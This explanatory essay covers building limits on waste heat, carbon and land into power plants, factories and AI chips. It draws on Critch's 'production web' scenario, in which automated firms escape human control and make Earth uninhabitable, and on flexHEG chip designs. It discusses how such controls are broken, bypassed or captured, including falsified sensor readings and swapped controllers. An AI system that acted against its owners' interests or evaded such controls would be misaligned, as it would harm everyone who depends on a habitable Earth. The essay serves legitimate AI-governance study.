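# Building protections for a habitable Earth into energy and industrial infrastructure

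## What does it mean to build protection of Earth into infrastructure?

An economy run largely by advanced AI systems could make Earth uninhabitable for humans as a side effect of its growth. Power plants, factories and data centres give off heat, release pollutants and take up land and sunlight, and machines can keep working in conditions that would kill people. A *habitability protection* is a limit meant to keep Earth's temperature, air, water and land within the range humans can survive. Environmental law already contains many such limits, but it relies on inspectors, regulators and courts to enforce them. *Embedded enforcement* would build that function into the equipment. A power plant, for example, would stop when it reached its limit, without a new decision from a court, a regulator or the plant's operator. The hope is that the limit would hold even after the people who wanted it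 had lost the influence to enforce it themselves.

### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, described a concrete example of the danger in 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In his story, software that assists managers works so well that they use it to automate their own jobs, and companies that don't do the same fall behind. Mostly automated firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities make deals faster than firms that wait for people, so they increasingly trade with each other. They are joined by manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, given materials, a site, a few 3D printers and electricity. Together these firms form what Critch calls a production web, a loop of companies that supply one another and need nothing from outside. For a time, people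 have plenty of cheap goods. Then the firms stop needing human customers, and they keep using up farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, which people need but machines don't, until everyone dies.

No agent in the story sets out to kill anyone. Critch wrote several versions, including one in which engineers lose their jobs before managers do and another in which banks keep pace with the automated firms, but the ending stays the same. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant, where if one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. On this view, if one reckless company were shut down, its competitors would still bring about the same ending. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) tells a shorter version. Solar panels earn more than crops on the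 same land, pollution that doesn't harm machines builds up, and most of the remaining people die within a few years of the end of farming. Critch and Tsimerman present this outcome as one people can still avoid.

One objection is that companies have human owners, who need breathable air and would presumably not let their companies destroy it. A revised version of the story in *TASRA* (2023), Critch and Russell's taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, partly answers this. In it, companies that insist on human workers cannot match the prices of those that do not, and almost all of them either fail or give in. This explains how owners lose day-to-day control, but it explains less well why software that works faithfully for its owners would still let their air run out. For that, the story also assumes that each company's real objectives sit in large, opaque networks, which its makers tuned to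 imitate successful business decisions. Built-in protections are meant for cases where AIs do not reliably serve the people who own them, or where the owners cannot bargain with one another. There would be much less need for them otherwise.

### What a written rule lacks

Ordinary law, the natural remedy, gradually fails in the production web, though it may be enough against firms that obey courts. The firms switch to digital currencies for speed, and auditors lose the paper trail. Because antitrust policy is guided by consumer welfare, the low prices of the firms' goods make it hard to build a legal case for harm. When governments demand better reports, some countries relax their rules to attract the firms, and stricter countries follow or fall behind. In a retelling in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), several states pass laws requiring human oversight of major business decisions, and other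 states then offer the companies tax incentives to move. *TASRA* gives a present-day parallel in privacy laws like those of the European Union and California, which may only determine where harmful algorithms run unless more jurisdictions adopt similar ones. By the time everyone in the scenario agrees on the danger, no one can close the facilities, because they are too well defended and people depend on them for daily needs.

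Enforcing a written rule requires someone who notices a violation when it happens, decides to act and can prevail. Embedded enforcement requires someone to act earlier, when the equipment is installed. Legal scholars have studied this difference for two decades, mostly in software. *Regulation by Software* (Grimmelmann, 2005) describes code as automated, because it makes decisions without further human intervention, and immediate, because it prevents a forbidden act rather than punishing it afterwards as a law would. Physical equipment can work the same way. *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?* (Ződi and Bódig, 2025) gives the example of satellite-controlled golf carts that cannot leave their path, whereas a driver could ignore a sign on the grass.

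Grimmelmann points out that software is more fragile than other regulators because a single flipped bit can take a program from working perfectly to failing completely, with no official to step in before the error takes effect. Embedded enforcement also does nothing about competition between countries. A limiter can keep working after political support for it fades, but a government that would waive an oversight law to attract a factory could just as easily waive the requirement to install one.

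### Four parts, and a heat cap

Industrial safety engineers already build systems that shut a process down automatically. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems* quotes the definition in the standard IEC 61511, under which such a system combines sensors, logic solvers and final elements. The sensors take measurements, the logic solvers apply a rule that compares those measurements with a limit, and the final elements, such as valves or switches, stop the machine. A system that protects Earth's habitability also needs a fourth part, the power to change the rule. In an ordinary factory the owner holds that power, which raises few questions, but a rule that protects habitability may restrain the owner.

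A power plant could have a cap on its *waste heat*. Almost all the energy people use eventually becomes waste heat, which Earth can lose only by radiating it to space. In this example the cap is 3,000 megawatts, about the heat output of a large nuclear reactor that delivers 1,000 megawatts of electricity.

The sensor has to cover all the heat the plant produces. The plant can compute the heat leaving in its cooling water by multiplying the mass of water per second by its heat capacity and its rise in temperature. When 48 tonnes of water a second warm by 10 degrees, they carry off about 2,000 megawatts. The electricity counts too, because it turns into heat wherever customers use it. An error of only 2 degrees in the measured rise, 8 instead of 10, would leave a fifth of the cooling-water heat out of the total.

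A rule might require a plant to stop when its average heat release over an hour exceeds 3,000 megawatts. A machine can apply that rule without interpretation, but the rule protects very little by itself. A hundred such plants could release 300,000 megawatts without breaking it, and two hundred could release twice as much. Earth's temperature depends on the total, so the rule must also limit the total. It can either lower each plant's limit as more plants are built or require every plant to hold one of a fixed number of permits before it starts.

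Reactor design offers a good model for the actuator. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, and if the current stops, the rods drop in and stop the chain reaction. Engineers could add an *interlock*, a device that prevents operation unless set conditions hold, so that current reaches the magnets only while the computed heat stays under the cap. A cut wire or a dead sensor would then stop the plant, which makes the interlock *fail-safe*, meaning that it stops the machine when it breaks.

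A *fail-deadly* device attacks when it malfunctions. In Critch's "flash war" story, two countries set their detection systems to answer any perceived attack with all-out annihilation, and one malfunction kills everyone. Critch and Tsimerman describe drone fleets with hard-coded red lines, where each automatic response crosses another line and leaders who want to stop look weak at home. Fail-safe design avoids this, but a shutdown can still harm people who depend on the machine. In *TASRA*, even the best case, an orderly shutdown of the production web, brings decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine. A fault that stopped every industrial plant on Earth at once would protect the climate but endanger the people who rely on what those plants produce.

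The designers must also decide who, if anyone, can change the rule. If nobody can, mistakes in the cap and problems the engineers did not foresee can never be corrected. But giving someone that power makes the protection only as reliable as whoever holds it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) addresses the same choice for AI chips and proposes that rules may change if, and only if, enough stakeholders specified in advance authorise the update. For the power plant, that could mean five signatures out of seven. The proposal also allows updates that alter the conditions for accepting later updates. This is useful as institutions evolve, but dangerous if they decay, because five signatories could reduce the requirement to one signature for all later updates.

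### Restricting, watching and triggering

Devices that could carry such a rule fall into three families: hardware restrictions, tamper-evident monitoring, and tripwires or dead-man switches.

*Hardware restrictions* limit what equipment can do. The most detailed recent proposals concern AI chips. Petrie and Aarne would place a "guarantee processor" next to each chip and seal both inside a protective enclosure. The processor would monitor the chip's work and could block any that violates the rules. A simpler variant uses an *expiring licence*, a cryptographic permission that equipment needs in order to run and that someone must renew periodically. The chip's manufacturer or a regulator would renew it, and the chip would need only new firmware, the low-level code on the device.

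*Tamper-evident monitoring* measures and records, and leaves the response to others. *Tripwires* act when a measured quantity crosses a threshold, as the heat cap does. *Dead-man switches* act when an expected signal stops, like a train that brakes when the driver lets go of a pedal. The families overlap. For example, an expiring licence is a hardware restriction that works as a dead-man switch, because the equipment stops if the licence isn't renewed.

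Tamper-evident and tamper-proof equipment do different jobs. *Tamper-evident* equipment shows a trace of interference that an inspector can find. *Tamper-proof* equipment resists interference by a stated class of attacker, often by disabling itself when disturbed. According to Petrie and Aarne, which one is needed depends on the adversary. Traces are enough to deter a covert adversary, one who fears discovery, and to verify what a chip has done. An overt adversary does not mind discovery, so guaranteeing what a chip will do in future requires an enclosure that disables the chip before the attacker gets through. In the design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a disturbance wipes the secret keys inside and can also blow a large number of microscopic fuses, which ruins the chip. An economy that no longer answers to inspectors is an overt adversary, so tamper-evident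 equipment would record its interference but not stop it.

Confidence in the stronger kind of protection should be modest. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that engineers have not yet tested existing techniques extensively on the high-performance chips used for AI training. Those chips run hot, so an enclosure has to let heat out without creating an opening for tampering. A turbine hall would pose a similar problem at a much larger scale.

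The parts of a habitability protection come from several fields, and nobody appears to have published a complete design that joins them. Industrial safety supplies the sensor, the logic and the actuator. AI-chip governance supplies the enclosures, the licences and the shared power to update, though much of this is still only proposed. Arms control has the longest record of using seals and inspections, and biology offers the main examples of instructions that copy themselves into each new generation. Work that starts from the planet's limits tends to ask for good conduct. For instance, the Exponential Roadmap Initiative's *New White Paper Calls on AI Hyperscalers to Align with Planetary Limits* (2026) presents a call for the largest AI-infrastructure companies to support efforts to stay within planetary boundaries. Such a call depends on the companies' continued goodwill, which embedded enforcement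 is meant to make unnecessary.

### Breaking, bypassing and capturing

A protection such as the heat cap can fail in three ways. *Breaking* means defeating the device, for example by feeding the sensor false readings or finding another way to hold up the control rods. *Capturing* means replacing or persuading whoever controls the device. The keyholders might then sign an update that raises the cap to 30,000 megawatts, and every component would still work as designed. *Bypassing* means building equipment without the device, such as a second plant with no cap next to the first. The first plant would still have its seals intact and pass every inspection.

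Most built-in protections work in good part because they are hard to bypass. A factory owner who dislikes the limiter on a turbine must still buy turbines from the few firms that make them. Petrie and Aarne similarly single out AI chips as a point of control because frontier AI development needs them in large numbers and their supply chain is highly concentrated. But they worry that attackers could divert components from the supply chain before the guarantee processor is added.

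The production web removes this support by definition, because its manufacturers can build almost anything from raw materials and electricity. In Critch's fastest version, factories build more factories in about six hours each. The web doesn't need to break the locks or persuade the keyholders, because it can build new equipment and leave alone all the *legacy equipment*, which was built while humans could still require protections in it. How much of the economy the locks cover then depends on its *doubling time*, the time it takes to double in size. After three doublings, legacy equipment makes up at most an eighth of the economy, even if none of it has worn out, and even perfect locks on it would not constrain the other seven-eighths.

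## Which physical limits would have to be enforced, and when would they bind?

A growing economy could raise Earth's temperature, take up its land and sunlight, and change the composition of its air and water. The limit on waste heat is the easiest to calculate. 80,000 Hours, in *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, calls it the hardest of Earth's limits to engineer around, though people might well run out of land first.

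### Earth's heat budget

Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over the whole globe, day and night. Over its surface of 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, that comes to about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts, or 120,000 terawatts (a terawatt, TW, is a million megawatts). To hold a steady temperature, the planet has to radiate the same amount back to space. Under the Stefan-Boltzmann law, a warm body radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre, where T is its temperature in kelvins, counted from absolute zero, and σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. A planet that radiates 240 watts per square metre should therefore be at 255 kelvins, or −18 °C. Earth's surface averages about 288 kelvins, or 15 °C, because greenhouse gases send part of its heat back down.

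Suppose machines add about 1,200 TW of heat, equal to 1% of what Earth absorbs from the Sun. The planet must then radiate 1% more. Because radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, the temperature needs to rise by only about a quarter of 1%, which is 0.7 degrees at 288 kelvins.

That figure leaves out climate feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice uncovers darker ground and sea. Doubling carbon dioxide adds nearly 4 watts per square metre, and climate scientists' central estimate is that this eventually warms the surface by about 3 degrees, including feedbacks. The extra 1% amounts to 2.4 watts per square metre, so at the same ratio it would warm the surface by about 1.8 degrees. This conversion is rough because heat released at the ground may not have quite the same effect, watt for watt, as a greenhouse gas. The oceans would also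 delay much of the warming for decades or longer.

Present energy use is far below that level. World energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, an average of about 19 TW, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). Fossil fuels supplied 86% of it, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy in 2025*, so most of it is new heat that sunlight would not have supplied. The 1% mark is 63 times higher, or almost exactly six doublings.

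Energy use can take centuries or a few years to double six times. According to UC San Diego Today, the physicist Tom Murphy calculated that it would reach 1,000 TW by 2200 if it continued its historical trend of growing tenfold each century. Binder (2026) estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. If its energy use grew at the same rate, it would reach the 1% mark in about six years.

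### Balbi and Lingam's model

The most careful published treatment comes from two astrophysicists interested in how long technological civilisations last. Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, begin with an energy balance at the planet's surface:

S(1 − A)/4 + εσT⁴/2 + Q = σT⁴

On the left are the three flows that warm the surface. S is the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square metre, and A is the *albedo*, the share that the planet reflects, about 0.3. The second term is heat from the atmosphere, which absorbs a fraction ε of the surface's infrared radiation and returns half of it downwards. Q is waste heat. The right side is the heat the surface gives off. Solving for the warming ΔT, relative to the temperature T₀ without waste heat, gives:

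ΔT/T₀ = [1 + 4Q/((1 − A)S)]^¼ − 1

The greenhouse term has dropped out, so the result is the same for any fixed atmosphere and the model contains no feedbacks. Balbi and Lingam assume that all the energy people use turns into heat on Earth, and that energy use grows by a constant percentage each year from its level in 1800.

Balbi and Lingam identify two warming thresholds. The lower is 6 degrees, at which some ecological simulations show a worldwide collapse of biodiversity. The upper is 42 degrees, which brings the surface to about 330 kelvins, where a "moist greenhouse" could set in and the planet could lose much of its water. Heat stress would make large regions unlivable for humans at around 12 degrees. Balbi and Lingam conclude that if energy use grows 1% a year, habitable conditions end within about 1,000 years of the start of exponential growth.

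The table applies their equation to an economy that starts from today's 19 TW.

| Heat released | Warming without feedbacks | Doublings from today | Years at 1% a year | Years at tenfold a century | Years at 15% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 TW | 0.7 °C | 6 | 420 | 180 | 30 |
| 10,400 TW | 6 °C | 9 | 630 | 270 | 45 |
| 88,000 TW | 42 °C | 12 | 850 | 370 | 60 |

Most of the model's other assumptions matter much less than the growth rate, because the time to a threshold depends only logarithmically on the amount of heat. If engineers somehow cut waste heat by 90%, an economy growing at 1% a year would reach the threshold about 230 years later, but one growing at 15% would reach it only 16 years later.

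*Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) claims to falsify the assumption of steady 1% growth statistically and argues that breaks between historical eras rule out any single exponential curve. This is a fair objection to the thousand-year date, and an automated economy would be another such break. But the objection does not change the thresholds, since 10,400 TW would warm the planet by the same amount whatever growth path led there. A habitability protection would therefore have to limit the level of power use.

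The lack of feedbacks is a more serious weakness. Balbi and Lingam checked their formula against climate simulations of the United States and western Europe in 2100, with waste heat of 1.2 watts per square metre. The formula gave 0.36 degrees of warming and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54. They call this good agreement, but winds carry heat out of a warmed region, so the comparison is a weak test of a planet that is warming everywhere. They also say their temperatures are probably underestimates. With the feedback ratio used above, about 4,000 TW would be enough to cause 6 degrees of warming, so energy use would reach that threshold one or two doublings sooner.

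A civilisation could also dim sunlight with reflective particles in the air or shades in space, or it could move its industry off the planet. Dimming would offset the heat but leave less light for crops and solar panels.

### Solar power, land and sunlight

Solar power might seem to avoid the problem, because its energy was arriving anyway. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, call solar and wind power thermodynamically safe for this reason. Balbi and Lingam show why that is too generous to solar. A panel is usually darker than whatever it covers, so it absorbs light that the ground would have reflected to space. In their formula, the added heat is

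Q = P × (A − A_s)/(1 − A_s)

where P is the power collected and A_s is the panel's albedo. For a perfectly black panel, that is 0.3 watts of extra heat for each watt collected, compared with a full watt for nuclear or fossil energy.

However, the formula assumes that panels turn all the light they absorb into useful power. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, which designs a solar power system for the fastest possible growth, uses an efficiency of 25% and a further factor of 0.8 for dust, heat and other losses, so its panels turn a fifth of the sunlight that falls on them into usable electricity. A black panel with this output, on ground that used to reflect 30% of sunlight, adds 1.5 watts of heat for each watt of electricity. A nuclear plant releases about 3, so solar power roughly halves the heat in this case. It adds even less heat over forest or sea, which reflect little light.

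Solar power's demand for land is much harder to reduce. A good site receives about 200 watts of sunlight per square metre on average, so a panel with 20% efficiency delivers 40 watts per square metre, and one terawatt takes 25,000 square kilometres, about the area of Sicily. After five doublings, an economy that ran entirely on such panels would need about 15 million square kilometres, roughly as much as all the world's cropland, while the extra heat would still be only about 900 TW, short of the 1% mark. After six doublings, the economy would need an area the size of Africa for its panels.

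Growing food takes a large area of sunlit land, even though plants store little of the light they receive. Asimov Press' *The Sunlight Budget of Earth* puts the combined share of solar panels, forests, grazing land, crops, wild plants and ocean plankton at about 0.5% of the sunlight absorbed at the surface, but a wheat field needs light across its whole area to store its tiny part. An economy could put its first panels on deserts, roofs and the open sea and leave farmland alone for several doublings, but a heat cap would not make it choose those places. That would take a separate limit on land, to prevent the outcome in Critch and Tsimerman's story, where buyers who want fields for panels outbid those who want them for crops.

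### Two much shorter countdowns

Some preprints from 2026 put the danger much closer. The most alarming, Zhu and Zhu's *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, gives humanity 6.5 years before warming reaches 1.5 °C. They say 0.3 degrees of warming remain before that point. On their figures, warming the climate system by one degree takes 4.76 × 10²³ joules, so 0.3 degrees takes 1.42 × 10²³. Earth currently absorbs 1.36 watts per square metre more than it radiates, and so gains 2.19 × 10²² joules a year. At that rate, the remaining warming would take 6.5 years.

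This calculation does not include AI. Zhu and Zhu name carbon emissions as the main cause of the imbalance and call AI's heat a minor factor for now. All human energy use, at 600 exajoules, equals less than 3% of the yearly heat gain. At most, the calculation estimates when the world will pass 1.5 °C if the imbalance stays constant. Governments chose 1.5 °C as a goal because risks grow with warming. Zhu and Zhu treat passing it as an irreversible collapse of the global ecosystem, but the calculation does not show such a collapse.

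In the faster scenario, heat from computing shortens the time remaining to four or five years. Even over five years, computers would have to release about 200 TW on average, more than ten times humanity's current total power use, so the conclusion about AI does not follow.

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) makes a sounder argument but chooses its starting point badly. It applies the recent growth rate of AI's electricity demand, 15% a year, to all the world's energy use, 633 exajoules a year, and calculates that waste heat would bring Earth's surface to 100 °C, which it calls the "Kelvin Limit", in 67 years. By the paper's own estimate, AI used only 1.5% of electricity in 2024 and would not match the rest of electricity demand until about 2050, so it could not push total energy growth close to 15% before then.

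Two other choices make the 67 years too long. The formula starts from 255 kelvins, the temperature of an Earth without a greenhouse effect, and starting from the real 288 takes off about five years. More importantly, it ends at 100 °C, and DSHR's Blog's *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) points out that humans could not survive anywhere near that temperature. At the same growth rate, warming would reach 6 degrees in about 45 years. Nachtrieb and Smith's simulation also supports the case that land runs out before the planet overheats, since solar panels cover the land by about 2100.

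### Carbon dioxide, oxygen and toxic releases

An economy that grew on fossil fuels would reach the carbon limit long before the heat limit. Balbi and Lingam give today's waste heat as 0.04 watts per square metre and the warming effect of greenhouse gases from human activity as 2.7, nearly 70 times as much. Carbon dioxide is easy to measure, and easy to attribute at the plant, because the operator knows how much fuel went in and each tonne of carbon burned makes about 3.7 tonnes of the gas. Once the gas has mixed into the atmosphere, its total can still be measured but can't be traced to individual emitters. A heat limit can apply to a rate, because waste heat stops when the machine stops. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so a carbon limit has to apply to everything released so far, and a device enforcing it would need to keep a running total through repairs and replacement.

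Oxygen is a much more distant concern. Burning fuel consumes about a kilogram of oxygen for every 13 megajoules of heat, and the atmosphere holds about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ kilograms of oxygen. Burning all the coal, oil and gas in Nachtrieb and Smith's estimate of world resources would use up about 4% of it, roughly equivalent to the drop in available oxygen from climbing 350 metres. The carbon dioxide released would be catastrophic before the loss of oxygen was. The firms in Critch's production web could exhaust the oxygen only by removing it in some way other than burning known fuels. Instruments can detect changes in oxygen of a few parts per million, and fuel records would again show who caused most of them.

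Limits on toxic releases are the hardest to build into equipment. There are thousands of harmful substances, an advanced chemical industry would keep inventing more, and a sensor detects only those it was designed for. An inspector can sample one factory's outlet, but tracing a pollutant in a river that a hundred factories share is much harder. Operators measure heat because overheating damages machines, but they would have no such reason to track a poison that harms only living things.

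### The aggregation problem

For heat, carbon and land, people's survival depends on the total, but a device built into a machine controls only that machine. A cap on each machine therefore fails if the number of machines can grow without limit. For example, 400,000 power plants could each obey the 3,000-megawatt cap and together release 1,200 TW.

Making each machine more efficient does not solve this either. Zhu and Zhu discuss the Jevons paradox, in which better efficiency makes a product cheaper, people buy more of it, and total energy use can rise. They propose judging AI by how much heat it saves elsewhere for each joule it uses, but that ratio could be high while total energy use kept rising.

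The devices could instead shut down when the average global temperature passes a limit. But temperature lags behind the release of heat. By Zhu and Zhu's figure for the heat needed to warm the climate by one degree, releasing 1,200 TW for a year would warm the planet by only about 0.08 degrees, which natural variation could easily hide. If the economy doubled every year, it would be releasing 9,600 TW three years later.

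That leaves a fixed number of permits, or a cap that shrinks as more machines are built. Both need someone to keep an accurate count of the machines, which no single device can do from inside its own enclosure. The count must include machines without devices, because if the limit on the total is L and those machines release U, the protected ones can share only L − U. Suppose all of today's equipment, 19 TW in total, had perfect devices, and later builders added 1,200 TW of equipment without any. Under a 1,200 TW limit, all the protected machines would shut down, including power plants and factories that people still depended on, and the total would fall by less than 2%.

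## How could power plants and factories be made to refuse harmful operation?

Engineers have long built machines that refuse dangerous operation, mainly to protect the machines and the people near them. Their methods range from a metal strip that melts to a sealed processor that checks digital signatures. A protection for Earth could draw on all of these methods. But an owner may want to remove the protection, so the most important feature of each method is how it keeps its limit in place.

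### Fuses, small pipes and self-limiting reactors

A fuse is a thin strip of metal that melts when too much current flows through it, which breaks the circuit. It needs no software, power supply or attention to work. But an owner who doesn't want the limit can bypass it. When screw-in fuses were common, people who were tired of replacing them sometimes put a coin in the socket, which kept the lights on but allowed the wiring to overheat.

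A designer can also limit a plant's output by making some of its parts too small to handle more. A power plant can't run for long if it produces more heat than its pumps, pipes and condenser can carry away, so a plant with a 3,000-megawatt cap could have a cooling system with no spare capacity. To exceed the cap, the owner would have to replace large pieces of equipment. That is expensive, but owners do it when they expect to gain more than it costs. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has approved more than 170 increases in the licensed power of American reactors. The largest kind raises power by up to 20% and usually requires major changes to turbines, pumps or transformers.

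In some reactors, the physics of the core limits the chain reaction. In April 1986, engineers at Experimental Breeder Reactor II in Idaho ran the reactor at full power, disabled its automatic shutdown and switched off the main coolant pumps. The core heated up and expanded, more neutrons escaped, and the chain reaction died down within minutes without damaging the fuel. This limit comes from the core's shape and materials, so an owner could remove it only by replacing the core.

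However, the core responds only to its own temperature, so it would shut down before its fuel melted but could run at full power for decades while the planet overheated. Fuses and undersized pipes likewise protect only the machine.

### Separate safety controllers

Engineers can choose what a safety instrumented system measures and the reading at which it stops the plant, so it can enforce a limit unrelated to the strength of the equipment. It is separate from the controller that runs the plant from day to day, so a fault in one doesn't disable the other. Engineers often install three sensors and set the system to stop the plant when at least two read past the limit. If one of three pressure gauges gives a false high reading, the plant keeps running, and if one sticks at a low reading, the other two can still trigger a shutdown.

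Industry grades these systems by how often they fail when needed. A system at safety integrity level 1 fails in fewer than one emergency in 10, at level 2 in fewer than one in 100, and at level 3 in fewer than one in 1,000. Even the middle grades would be good enough to protect a limit on the world's total heat against random faults. If 400,000 capped plants together released 1,200 terawatts and one cap in 1,000 failed, 400 plants could exceed their limits. If each ran 20% over, together they would add only 0.24 terawatts.

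But these grades assume that failures happen by chance. An owner who wants more output will look for a weakness, and a weakness in one controller probably exists in every copy of it. In 2017, intruders planted malicious software in the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers had a physical key switch to prevent reprogramming, but staff had left it in the position that allowed reprogramming. The plant's engineers discovered the intrusion only because the intruders made a mistake that caused the controllers to shut the plant down.

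Safety systems can also fail without an attack. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005, a gauge on a petrol tank stuck, and the independent switch that should have stopped the filling didn't work. Staff had not fitted the padlock needed to hold the switch's test lever in its working position. About 250,000 litres of petrol overflowed, and the vapour exploded.

An explosion destroys the plant, so owners, insurers and regulators all want a safety system like this to work, and they test it regularly. A heat cap lacks the owner's support, because an owner who exceeds it gains the extra output and bears only a tiny share of the warming. The device therefore has to restrain the same person who maintains it.

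### A chip sealed against its owner

The most developed design for restraining an unwilling owner is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), a sealed AI chip with a guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to build each part.

The enclosure has to detect an intruder. One option is a fine conducting track that winds back and forth through the walls. A circuit constantly measures the track's electrical properties, which change if a drill cuts or bends it. A battery keeps the sensors working when someone unplugs the chip. If the sensors detect tampering, large capacitors can destroy the chip by sending a surge through it, and a manufacturer could add these to existing boards. Antifuses, tiny links that a high voltage connects permanently, can also make the chip unusable, but designers have to build them in from the start. A more experimental option is a small charge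 of nanothermite, which burns hot enough to destroy the circuits.

The guarantee processor works best as an interlock on the only path by which data and instructions enter the chip. There it can stop the chip by closing the path, without relying on the chip's own reports of what it is doing. It can also encrypt everything that leaves the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on the fast links between chips would take computing work equal to about 3% of an Nvidia H100's capacity. To guard against a hidden flaw in the guarantee processor, they suggest publishing its design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen samples. They also suggest running three processors from different manufacturers and taking a vote among their outputs, as chemical plants do with three sensors.

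When a new rule arrives, the processor computes a digital fingerprint of it and checks each signature against a list of authorised signers. It ignores duplicate signatures and installs the rule once it has counted enough valid ones. A small adjustment to a number might need fewer signatures than a complete rewrite. An owner could decline to install an unwelcome rule, so the design can require an expiring licence that works only with recent versions.

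David "davidad" Dalrymple, who proposed flexHEGs, originally wanted the rules to restrict later rules as well, so that no majority could remove certain guarantees. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, which he co-wrote, says this is most likely infeasible in early versions. Such a restriction would need a bottom layer of code that nobody could ever change, and a formal language exact enough to define ideas such as "adding a backdoor". A heat cap is easier to define, because "No update may raise the limit above 3,000 megawatts" needs only a comparison of two numbers. It would still depend on the unchangeable code, though, and nobody could fix a flaw in that code.

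### One permitted run and one refused

Petrie and Aarne work out one rule in detail, a cap on the number of operations used to train an AI model. In their example, the system allows up to 10²⁶ operations and then halts.

Suppose a company wants to train a model on 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. It first switches every chip off and on to clear its memory, and each interlock starts a new count at zero. Whenever one chip sends data to another, its interlock attaches a log of how many operations each chip has contributed so far. The receiving interlock copies any new entries and keeps the highest figure for each chip.

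The count needs a separate entry for each chip so that no work is counted twice. If one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back, the true total is 3,000. A single running total would give 5,000, because it would add the first chip's 2,000 again when the data returned. After 30 days the 10,000 chips have done about 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the limit. The interlocks then release the finished model with a signed certificate of the count.

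If the company uses 100,000 chips, they reach 10²⁶ operations on the 29th day and the run halts. The company might try to save the unfinished model, clear the counters and load it again as if it were new. To prevent this, the interlocks can block any data from outside the cluster unless an auditor confirms that it is what the company claims, or there is proof that its fingerprint existed three months earlier. With that delay, training a model with 10²⁷ operations would take ten restarts and at least 30 months.

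The chip can't detect how anyone will use the result. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* gives the example of searching a computer system for flaws, where the calculation is the same whether the user plans to repair the flaws or exploit them.

### From the chip to the turbine

A device that enforces a heat cap doesn't have to determine what the power is for, because a megawatt warms the planet equally whether it runs a hospital or a weapons factory. The device only has to measure and count.

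Adding up a total is harder for power plants than for chips. Chips that train a model together have to exchange data constantly, and the interlocks use those messages to keep count. Power plants don't need to exchange data this way, and a turbine's fuel, air and water carry no record of what other turbines have released. An electricity grid could partly substitute for the messages by accepting power only from plants with a valid permit, but a factory with its own power plant wouldn't need the grid.

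Measurement is also harder in a power plant than in a chip. The guarantee processor can observe a chip's operations because they happen inside the enclosure, but a turbine's energy leaves through pipes, chimneys and cables. An owner can make even a sealed thermometer give a misleading reading by changing the water around it. Honest operators also get such measurements wrong. In the early 2000s, faulty readings from ultrasonic flow meters let reactors at the Byron and Braidwood plants in Illinois run slightly above their licensed power.

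The best defence against false readings is to measure the same thing in several ways. Petrie and Aarne recommend this for chips, because an attacker would have to falsify every source consistently. The defence is stronger for a power plant, because the heat from the fuel has to equal the electricity plus the heat that leaves the plant. If an owner used a false temperature reading to hide 400 megawatts of heat in the cooling water, they would have to falsify the fuel records by the same amount.

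At an aluminium smelter, the metal produced provides an even better check on electricity use. A smelter makes aluminium by passing a current through molten salt and uses about 14 megawatt-hours of electricity per tonne. By Faraday's law, a cell that carries 500,000 amperes can produce at most 168 kilograms of aluminium an hour. The weight of the metal that leaves the smelter therefore shows the minimum current used, whatever the electricity meter reads. But an owner who controls both the scales and the meter can falsify both, so someone else must control at least one of them.

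Power plant equipment is also harder to seal than a chip. In the most secure version of the chip design, the guarantee processor shares a piece of silicon with the circuits it restrains, and an attacker would probably need a tool such as a focused ion beam to separate them. A turbine's controller sits in a cabinet, and several companies sell replacements, so an owner could leave the sealed controller untouched and connect the turbine to another one. A solar farm is closer to the chip, because inverters under fast digital control convert its direct current to the grid's alternating current. But anyone able to make inverters could make one without the rule.

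Maintenance also makes sealing difficult. Petrie and Aarne would prefer that nobody open an enclosure after it is sealed, and suggest including spare chips so that the system can survive a few failures. A power plant can't carry a spare turbine for every fault, and its machinery needs regular overhauls. A practical design would probably seal only the sensors, the controller and the final valve or switch, and leave the rest of the plant accessible, which would also let the owner alter it.

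Finally, the response to tampering has to be milder than it is for chips, because destroying a power plant could leave a city without heating in winter, while destroying a chip costs its owner money. False alarms would also be more serious. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that even a low rate of false alarms could disrupt a cluster of thousands of chips. If each of 100,000 devices had one false alarm a century, there would still be almost three a day. Instead of destroying its equipment, a plant could shut down in an orderly way and wait for an authorised repair, but an attacker could use that time to replace the controller.

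### How ready the parts are

Some of the hardware exists already. Companies have sealed small cryptographic processors against tampering for decades, and Petrie and Aarne count four such devices with the highest rating under the US government's FIPS 140 standard. They know of no public break of any of them, but they think governments could probably defeat the best enclosures available today, at a cost per device they can't estimate. This matters for a protection against capable AI systems, which might be at least as skilled at such attacks as today's governments.

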